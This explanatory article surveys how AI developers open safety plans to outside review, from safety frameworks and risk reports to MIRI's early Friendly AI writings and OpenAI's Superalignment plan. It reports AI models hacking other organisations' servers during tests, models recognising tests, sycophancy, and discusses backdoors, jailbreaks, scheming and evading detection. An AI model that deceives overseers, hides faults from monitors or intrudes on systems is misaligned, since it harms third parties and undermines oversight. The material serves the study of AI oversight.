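# How AI research organisations open their technical plans to evaluation by outside experts

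## What is a technical plan, and what would it take for outsiders to evaluate it?

A technical plan is an organisation's account of how it will build an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system and keep it safe, and why it expects this to work. Such organisations range from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit of the 2000s, to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of any such plan concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The rest covers more familiar precautions, such as guarding the system against theft and misuse by customers.

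Outside experts, meaning researchers with relevant qualifications who do not work for the organisation, can judge a plan only as far as the organisation discloses it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare "frontier" AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) with cars, aircraft and food supply chains, which often undergo stricter independent scrutiny. In many cases, that scrutiny began only after a disaster.

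### Where a plan appears

A plan is usually spread across several documents. The organisation claims different things in each, so what an expert can check also varies.

A research agenda lists the problems an organisation will work on and its reasons for choosing them. The organisation is claiming that these are the right problems and that solving them would make the system safer. An expert can ask whether the list leaves out something important, and whether anyone could recognise a solution. Anthropic publishes something close to an agenda in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals for its safety work. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders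 for reporting such flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the measure of success as a report comparing the two sets of findings, and lists the goal as completed in October 2026. Anthropic set the goal, made the comparison and judged the result itself. An outside expert who had the comparison could dispute that judgment.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it will apply. Twelve companies had published one as of May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections, including automatic filters on use and controls against theft, for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical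 or biological weapons. The rule implies that the danger begins at roughly that level of capability and that the protections are sufficient above it. Outside experts can examine both claims, as well as the tests the company uses to decide whether a model has reached that level. They also need to distinguish promises from other statements. Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns, and says that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

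A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had meant following set design rules until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted safety cases.

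Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components, and they sketch one for an imaginary AI model:

- The objective is a stated level of risk. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective. Here the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried.
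- The evidence includes test results and reports from outsiders who attacked the model.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch allows for a certain amount of later improvement in the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

An expert can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, whether the evidence supports those claims, and whether the conditions still hold. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

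A framework covers a whole company, while a safety case covers one system. A company cannot show that a system is safe just by following every rule in its framework. Buhl and colleagues point out that it would also have to justify the rules, for instance by explaining why a model below the capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

A company publishes a system card with a new model to report which tests it ran, what results it got and what safeguards it put in place. These claims are mostly factual. An expert can check whether the tests measure what the company thinks they measure, but only if the card describes them well enough, which it often does not. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, details of how a company reached its results can be scant.

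A risk report is a company's written assessment of the risk that its current models pose, with evidence and reasoning. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whereas a system card comes out with each model. The report covers all the company's public models and some that it uses only internally. The company must state the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company's list of the ways things could go wrong is sufficient. The section also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This layout lets a reviewer examine each claim separately and work out what happens to the conclusion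 if it is false.

### Why a developer's own judgement is not enough

The case for outside review is that employees' judgement can go wrong even though they probably know the system better than any outsider.

Developers may misjudge their own plans partly for psychological reasons. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) warn that developers who write their own safety cases are at risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Brundage and colleagues add the danger of groupthink, in which members of close teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. OpenAI acknowledges the risk in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), where it gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for bringing in outsiders.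 It also describes how outside assessors influenced its testing of gpt-oss, a model whose internal parameters anyone can download. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and it changed its method after the assessors criticised it.

A developer also has a financial incentive to release a capable model early and stay ahead of its rivals, and it decides when the model is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and they describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off too soon to keep a launch on schedule. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. An outsider whose income does not depend on the launch is better placed to resist this pressure, though some outsiders have commercial ties of their own.

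The third reason, which would hold even if developers were unbiased, is that much of the harm falls on people who had no say. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which companies' AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced in July that its AI had entered the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed three similar intrusions only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired. The victims had not agreed to the tests and could not have examined the precautions. A company that weighs risks for itself has less reason to count damage to strangers than damage to its own business.

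None of this makes outside review reliable by itself. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security, and reviewing also takes money and staff time.

### What a reviewer judges

"Reviewing a plan" can mean at least three things: asking whether the plan would work if the company followed it, whether the company is following it, and whether the evidence is sound.

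Homewood and colleagues distinguish adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework would keep risk down if followed, from compliance reviews, which assess whether the company follows it. A compliance reviewer needs the public text and may also need internal reports, interviews with staff, and access to the code and monitoring systems. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside party to review compliance about once a year, but limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore find that the company followed its policy without judging whether the policy keeps people safe.

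The soundness of the evidence is a separate question. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in the framework's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, which broke the rules but was probably harmless. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. This lapse is more worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe even when the company meets every deadline. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating a model's abilities to be low, but a reader who has only the company's summary cannot tell whether that is right.

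A reviewer may have to ask many questions about even a short plan. Suppose that a company's whole plan is "We will test the model before release." The company could keep this promise by asking the model one question on launch day. To judge whether the plan would work, a reviewer would first need to know what harms the tests look for and how large a harm must be to count. DeepMind's safety case left "severe harm" undefined, so Barrett and colleagues had to supply a definition themselves. The reviewer would also need to know whether "the model" includes the tools, memory and filters that customers will get. Other questions are what result would stop the release, who has the authority to stop it, and how long a good result stays valid if the company keeps changing the model.

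Testing a model just before its public release may come too late for some risks. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before the public sees it.

To check whether the company had followed its plan, the reviewer would want the dates and records of the tests and an account of the release decision. The reviewer would also want to know how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, whether the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested, and whether the company left out any results. Even a careful test may reveal little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about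 a model outside the specific settings of the test.

### Three ways of opening a plan

How the company opens its plan determines which of these questions a reviewer can answer. The simplest way is to publish it, so that anyone can read and criticise it, including people the company would never have invited. Barrett and colleagues worked mainly from DeepMind's published paper, with little help from the company. In the invented example, the company could publish its definition of harm, its threshold for stopping a release and the name of the person who decides, probably without revealing anything about how the model works. Publication is much less useful for checking the company's conduct. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

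Under controlled access, the company shows unpublished material to chosen reviewers on agreed conditions. OpenAI has given outside testers access to early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. In return, the testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has worked from an unredacted version of one of Anthropic's risk reports, meaning one with no passages removed (METR, 2026). The conditions also cover testing time. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra model and got four, according to NPR. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, the time often needed is 20 business days or more.

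Controlled access lets the reviewer see more, but the public has to take more on trust. After METR studied internal data on the pace of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted much of the resulting report. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

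The company can also host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it with access to its internal systems and staff. In principle, they can watch a plan being carried out, which they can't do by reading a document. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want them to examine training, oversight and safeguard practices as well as the models. Anthropic has given METR employee-level access (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, October 2026). In November, OpenAI made a similar arrangement with four organisations, whose access can include source code, training data and discussions with its engineers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

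Assessors who work inside a company may still not see all of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal messages. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, based on how much the auditor has to take the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

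## Why could outside experts not assess the earliest plans?

The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, wrote some of the first plans for making an advanced AI safe. It put them online and asked for comments, but critics found the plans hard to assess because they contained few claims anyone could check.

### What the first two plans specified

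Eliezer Yudkowsky was the institute's main researcher. In a message to a mailing list, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he announced that a first draft was circulating for commentary. The finished work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), is nearly as long as a book. Its aim was an AI that would benefit people and not harm them, even after becoming far more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would eventually fail.

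Yudkowsky assumed that the programmers would make mistakes, including about what is good, and he wanted the AI to be able to correct them. The AI would treat its first goals as the work of fallible people and re-examine them using the deeper principles by which people choose between moral beliefs, such as a dislike of circular reasoning. Its final values would rest on what nearly all humans have in common, to keep out the quirks of any one programmer. Yudkowsky thought that if everyone's preferences were combined, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, since each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes would add up.

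He also required the AI's values to be at least as definite as the intuitions people already share. He wrote that probably 95% of people would agree that an AI should not exterminate humanity to solve a famous mathematics problem.

Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* explains that Yudkowsky was describing a system of goals, not the architecture of the intelligence that would pursue them, so a reviewer had to imagine the rest of the machine. Some of the requirements also had no measure. For example, the process of self-correction had to be "complex enough to prevent accidental circular logic", but Yudkowsky did not explain in his list of requirements how anyone would know when it was. He called one central conclusion "very tentative" and expected it to bear more weight once people were building experimental systems. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, praised the work as the most intelligent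 writing about AI he had read in many years, but he could judge only the reasoning because there was no system on which to test it.

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should aim to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

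Yudkowsky worked out parts of this plan in some detail. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If people's wishes proved too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it before the programmers irrevocably set the AI in motion.

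The goal was detailed enough for readers to argue with, and some did. Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. When a reader found this disturbing, he replied that programmers who ruled out that outcome in advance would be taking over the world themselves.

Outside experts could not assess the means because the essay, in Yudkowsky's words, "doesn't say how to do it". It describes the step from knowing Fred's brain to knowing Fred's volition only as "something complicated". Yudkowsky named three problems: keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and designing a framework for the goal that does not automatically wipe out humanity. He thought the last was the hardest, but the essay dealt with the choice of goal. Experts also had no settled version to assess, since he declared the essay obsolete after two days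 and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

He did not want much debate about the results, either. To speculate about what the AI would do, members of his mailing list had to donate to the institute, starting at $10 for 48 hours, though anyone could point out a problem for free. Outsiders could learn what the institute's goals were and why it held them, but not whether it had any way to achieve them.

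### Objections to the argument

By 2010, people influenced by the institute were telling other AI developers that their work could kill everyone. Goertzel was one of those developers. The institute had helped to fund his project, OpenCog, and he still advised the institute, but he had come to disagree with its central claim. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, summarised that claim as follows: anyone who builds an advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably cause human extinction. He could not find the argument for it written out anywhere, so he assembled one from conversations and online material. It had four premises:

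- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- An AI that does this will probably not respect humans' right to exist, unless its makers designed it to be provably friendly.

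Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first "reasonably plausible" and doubted the rest. He noted that human values have changed throughout history and thought them fairly robust. He considered rapid self-improvement possible but very unlikely until an AI had clearly matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no firm view on the last premise. He wanted to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and study their ethics by experiment. He was also defending his own project, which the institute's supporters had told him they hoped would fail.

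He also doubted the remedy. A proof that a real computer is safe relies on assumptions about physics that physicists may later revise. It would require stating "safety" as a mathematically precise goal, which nobody knew how to do.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined that the institute had a formal argument for the safety of its AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. In support he quoted Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers have had decades of practice in proving systems secure and still make mistakes, both in the proofs and in their definitions of security. The makers of an all-powerful AI would have no chance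 to experiment first. If Karnofsky was right, even excellent expert review could not have made such a plan safe.

His second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. He thought the institute simply assumed that an advanced AI would be an "agent", which calculates the best action and carries it out. A "tool" makes the same calculation but shows the result to the user, as Google Maps does with a route. Karnofsky believed that even a very advanced AI could work as a tool, and that people could use it to test ideas for a safe agent.

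Third, he thought the institute's picture of the future was too specific, because more limited kinds of AI might change the world so much that any theory devised beforehand would be useless. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the institute's idea of "Friendly" goals would end up irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

### Objections that nobody outside had tested the work

Both critics also complained about gaps in what the institute had published, an objection that would have held even if the institute was right about AI. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument, and he asked readers to send him one. He had not found a design either. He had sketched an AI of his own that needed far too much computing power to be built, and he believed that even this was closer to a provably friendly AI than anything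 the institute had made public.

Karnofsky had read a very large proportion of the institute's public arguments and thought them "too vague" to rebut. He could imagine several answers to each of his objections, but the institute had not committed to any of those answers, so outside experts had no definite position to refute.

GiveWell had struggled for some time to assess the institute's plans. GiveWell (2010) took the risks of AI seriously but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell (2011) recorded an exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought well of the institute's work. Tallinn hoped for research into "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave abnormally. He granted that their exact value was hard to assess because nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that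 this was exactly his issue.

Since he could not judge the theory by its results, Karnofsky looked for indirect signs of quality. He wanted endorsements from impressive people, achievements an outsider would recognise (such as a commercially successful invention), and targets the institute could fail to meet. He found few of these. Supporters pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he knew of no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. Its targets were either basic ("design a new website") or vague ("publish more papers").

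The organisation's activities also seemed remote from its purpose. Karnofsky (2011) had asked staff to list everything they were doing, and the list began with a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet. He was also troubled by a 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. All this could help a donor decide whether to trust the organisation, but it was much weaker evidence about the theory, since a well-run institute with famous backers could still be wrong about AI.

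### How the institute replied

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, conceded much of the second complaint. After reading a draft, he told Karnofsky that his objections were either correct or had not been answered "in clear argumentative writing". In a longer reply, Muehlhauser explained that writing out hundreds of arguments would take a lot of resources, and that researchers had worked out much of their thinking in conversation. Outsiders could not examine that thinking. The institute had also made little use of the outsiders it already knew. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser recalled telephoning the institute's advisers when he took the job. Most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

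He conceded less on the argument itself. He agreed that building a safe AI might be too hard even for the best researchers, but said that the institute had only ever claimed to reduce the risk. He argued that tools had hidden dangers too, and that they would not solve the problem of competition. Even if the first six teams to build an advanced AI made tools, the seventh could make an agent, because agents are more powerful. He was right about the incentive, as AI companies now compete to build agents.

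Yudkowsky argued in the comments that calling a system a tool does not make the mathematics behind it much easier to get right. To settle the matter, one reader suggested that the institute state as a theorem that a sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, try to prove it, and submit the proof to mathematicians and computer scientists. Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe the statement in that form. He offered a looser one about how tools and agents go wrong, which may well be true but which a mathematician could not have checked.

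Muehlhauser answered the charge that the institute's theory would become irrelevant by saying that the institute was not betting on a single theory. It wanted to train experts who could tell which research was likely to matter. Karnofsky pointed out that this made the institute harder to evaluate. Outsiders can compare an organisation that has a narrow mission with its rivals and hold it to its deadlines, but they have to rely on their impression of the staff when the mission is broad.

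Some supporters did not think the quality of the institute's work was decisive. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met argued that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity, because its goal was so important. Expert review could not count against this argument, because no review could show that the chance was zero. The institute's most prominent figures, including Yudkowsky, rejected this argument.

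### From a vision to a list of problems

The institute, now MIRI, began to state its problems more precisely. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps starting on Facebook. In December 2014 MIRI published a technical research agenda by its researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, along with papers on particular problems.

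Soares and Fallenstein focused on questions that would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. One was how an AI should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Another was how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. A third was how to build an AI that would let its operators correct it or switch it off, even though switching it off would prevent it from achieving its goals.

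Mathematicians could now check whether a proof was correct, whether the result was new and whether it solved the stated problem, even if they did not share MIRI's view of the future. It was still much harder to judge whether solving these problems would make a real AI safer. The agenda gave reasons to think it would, but it contained no experiment that could show those reasons to be wrong.

### What the commissioned reviews found

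In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, commissioned reviews of several of MIRI's papers. It wanted to know how good the papers were as technical work and how far they would help to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Its technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, wrote some of the reviews, and academics whose names it withheld wrote the others. Christiano already had a connection to MIRI, as he had been developing an approach to mathematical logic that came out of a 2012 MIRI workshop, according to the Open Philanthropy conversation.

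Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda, and thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder could support. It compared the work it reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had drawn attention and talented people to the subject. MIRI told its supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement, referred them to the funder's reservations and continued with the agenda.

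For the first time, outsiders could read a detailed expert assessment of MIRI's work. The reviewers judged both the quality of the papers and the importance of the agenda. They could support their view of the papers' quality by pointing to the mathematics, but their view of the agenda's importance depended, as MIRI's own did, on what they expected advanced AI to be like.

The reviews were soon out of date. A few days after the grant announcement, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published a paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. The method treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays out if the statement is true. No trader using a reasonably fast strategy should be able to make unlimited profits at these prices while risking a limited sum. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that a computer program can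 meet this condition in principle, but theirs is far too slow to be practical.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had given MIRI's work on logical induction a very positive review. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as outstanding in the eyes of the field. On balance its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical about MIRI's research, but the review had persuaded it that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. Another reason for the award was that the field had grown, so a large grant to MIRI no longer risked making MIRI's approach look like the only one. A mathematician could check the proofs in the logical induction paper, but outsiders had to take Open Philanthropy's word for the reviewer's standing and could not question the reviewer about why the result mattered.

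### Why outsiders could not judge the later research

MIRI had meanwhile begun a new line of research, and in November 2018 Soares, by then its executive director, announced that most of the results would stay private by default. Researchers would publish a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. One of his reasons was the worry that some results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Some of the older mathematical work continued in public. Outsiders had little more than a general description of the new research's aims, so they again had to judge MIRI by its people and reputation.

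In December 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had largely failed. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus, and MIRI began looking for other strategies. The admission went against MIRI's interests, which is a reason to believe it. But because MIRI had kept most of the work private, other researchers could not tell whether the ideas were wrong, whether MIRI had carried them out badly or whether it had given up too early. Anyone who later had the same ideas would have to test them for themselves.

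## What did critics find missing from the companies' alignment plans?

In December 2022, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked the companies building advanced AI to publish their alignment plans. He made the request on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI had published a plan that August. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with it but thought it very important that the company had a plan and had said what it was, and they invited readers to criticise it. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, though Bensinger had not shown either company a draft of the challenge. When a reader asked about MIRI's own alignment plan, Bensinger replied that it did not currently have one.

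Critics have made three complaints about the companies' plans, often without distinguishing between them. The first is that a plan has too little detail for anyone to judge, which the company could fix by publishing more. The second is that the details are wrong, in which case the company needs a better argument or a different plan. The third is that a plan depends on discoveries nobody has made, so experts can't say whether it would work even if the company describes it fully and honestly.

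### OpenAI's plan to have AI do the research

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike and two colleagues described a plan with three steps.

The companies would begin by training AI with human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and people preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger without this training. But the method depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. OpenAI expected that to become much harder once models took on tasks such as finding every flaw in a large program, and it warned that models might learn to tell people what they wanted to hear.

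The next step was therefore to train AI to help people judge. In one experiment, a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws. The criticisms helped even with summaries that people had written to look plausible but be wrong.

Finally, OpenAI would build an AI that could do alignment research faster and better than people. It thought a method that would keep working however capable AI became was probably very difficult to find, so it hoped to align a system just good enough to take over the search, while human researchers reviewed the system's work.

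OpenAI itself acknowledged that it was investing too little in understanding how models work internally. It also warned that an AI assistant with a subtle bias might amplify that bias in the systems it helped to judge. Finally, it said that the least capable AI that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

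Søren Elverlin, who runs a reading group on AI safety, took up MIRI's invitation in *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* (2023). He applied a management checklist for goals, which should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. OpenAI wanted AI that was "value aligned" and followed human intent, but it had not defined either phrase precisely, and nobody had a good way to measure either one. The plan had no dates and no criteria for moving from one step to the next, so readers could not tell when OpenAI would start handing research over to AI. It also gave very little detail about how OpenAI would divide its resources.

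OpenAI could have published a schedule or a budget, but not a good measure of alignment, because none existed. Elverlin also found part of the plan implausible. OpenAI hoped to build an AI narrow enough to be fairly safe but still able to do alignment research. Elverlin objected that research seemed to need general reasoning, and that an AI with that ability could be dangerous. If he was right, the plan would have failed even with more detail.

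Elverlin also worried about what would happen if the plan failed. He doubted that OpenAI's chief executive would stop work on more capable systems at the alignment team's request if the team discovered that it could not build an AI that was both useful for alignment research and safe. The plan did not name any finding that would make the company stop, or anyone with the authority to stop it.

OpenAI had promised to be transparent about how well its methods worked in practice. ChatGPT came out three months after the plan, and users found ways round its safeguards within about a day. Elverlin took this as a sign that the launch had gone worse than OpenAI expected. A commenter replied that OpenAI might have wanted people to find the weaknesses so that it could fix them. Neither could settle the matter, because OpenAI had not published what it expected. As a remedy, Elverlin mentioned Yudkowsky's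 suggestion that a company write down its prediction and publish a "hash", a short code computed from the text that does not reveal it. When the company later releases the prediction, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the wording has not changed.

Elverlin's harshest charge was that OpenAI's alignment work might be for show, like a polluter's environmental advertising. Another commenter largely agreed that the plan lacked detail, but pointed out that a sincere company with an unfinished plan might have published the same thing. Elverlin conceded that the charge was very speculative. The plan's vagueness is only weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, though it is good evidence that outsiders cannot evaluate the plan.

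### Whether people could check the AI's research

The last step of OpenAI's plan would work only if people could check research they had not done and perhaps could not have done. Leike defended this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and customers can compare smartphones without being able to build one.

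His best evidence came from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Even so, separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. If a conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree on about 62% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. The committees could also agree and both be wrong. Most authors also aren't trying to sneak a harmful flaw past the reviewers, whereas a misaligned AI might be.

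Leike himself pointed out that someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and that a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers suspected that a program was malicious, they could not safely run it. Leike thought it might then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find the flaw.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith surveys how a plan to use AIs for alignment research might fail. He starts with the difficulty of evaluating the research, which reviewers could struggle to do even if the AIs were not actively working against people.

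Leike admitted that alignment researchers largely disagreed about which theoretical work counted as progress. He proposed measuring smaller things and improving them step by step. For example, OpenAI had compared the flaws a model could recognise in its own work with the flaws it would point out when asked. The gap was surprisingly small, which suggested that the model left out few of the flaws it could recognise, but the gap did not shrink as models grew. Leike granted that measures like this would not track progress all the way to a full solution.

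To answer the objection that any AI able to help would be too dangerous, he also gave an example of one that would be useful and fairly safe. It would prove mathematical theorems, and a simple program could check every proof. But people would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving. The reviewers of MIRI's mathematics had the same difficulty when they judged whether that work mattered.

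Another objection was that an AI able to do alignment research could also do the research that makes AI more capable. Leike accepted much of this, since most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning. He thought that other researchers would automate such work anyway, and that a company could then move computing power to alignment whenever its safety methods fell short. This would work only if the company were willing to move it.

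### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

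The new plan had a deadline and a budget, two of the things Elverlin had found missing. Its test of success also involved outsiders, since OpenAI would have to convince the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem.

OpenAI's team aimed to build an automated researcher with roughly human ability and then use vast amounts of computing power to speed up its work. To check that the researcher was aligned, other programs would search for problems in its behaviour and internal workings. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI said plainly that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI and that it needed scientific breakthroughs.

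In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the announcement described the problem as well as anyone could hope and praised the resources behind it, but he was deeply sceptical of the method. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an AGI, so OpenAI would have to align a potentially dangerous system before it had any automated help. Each AI would then align a more capable successor, which Mowshowitz compared to a game of telephone, where a message gets more garbled each time someone passes it on.

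He also doubted the tests, because researchers who deliberately train misaligned models can plant only the faults they have thought of, and he worried most about faults they had not anticipated. Training the AI to avoid whatever the tests detected might teach it to avoid detection. OpenAI had published enough for him to raise these objections to the plan's content, but he noted that it had not explained what it would do if it reached the deadline without a solution.

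Yudkowsky asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing or moving too slowly. Leike said the team would measure progress on each part of its research, see how well it could align GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, and watch how quickly AI was developing. Mowshowitz objected strongly to using GPT-5, arguing that the team would learn little about aligning a superintelligence whether its methods succeeded or failed on that model. Methods that worked on a model people could still supervise might fail on a superintelligence, and methods that would eventually work might fail on GPT-5 because it was not capable enough.

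Mowshowitz wrote that if he were pursuing this approach, he would first try to get a less capable AI to align a more capable one. The team published an experiment along these lines in December 2023. It used a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to supervise the training of GPT-4. On language tasks, the resulting model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 and far better than its supervisor. Outside researchers could examine and repeat the experiment, but it did not test supervision of a deceptive model.

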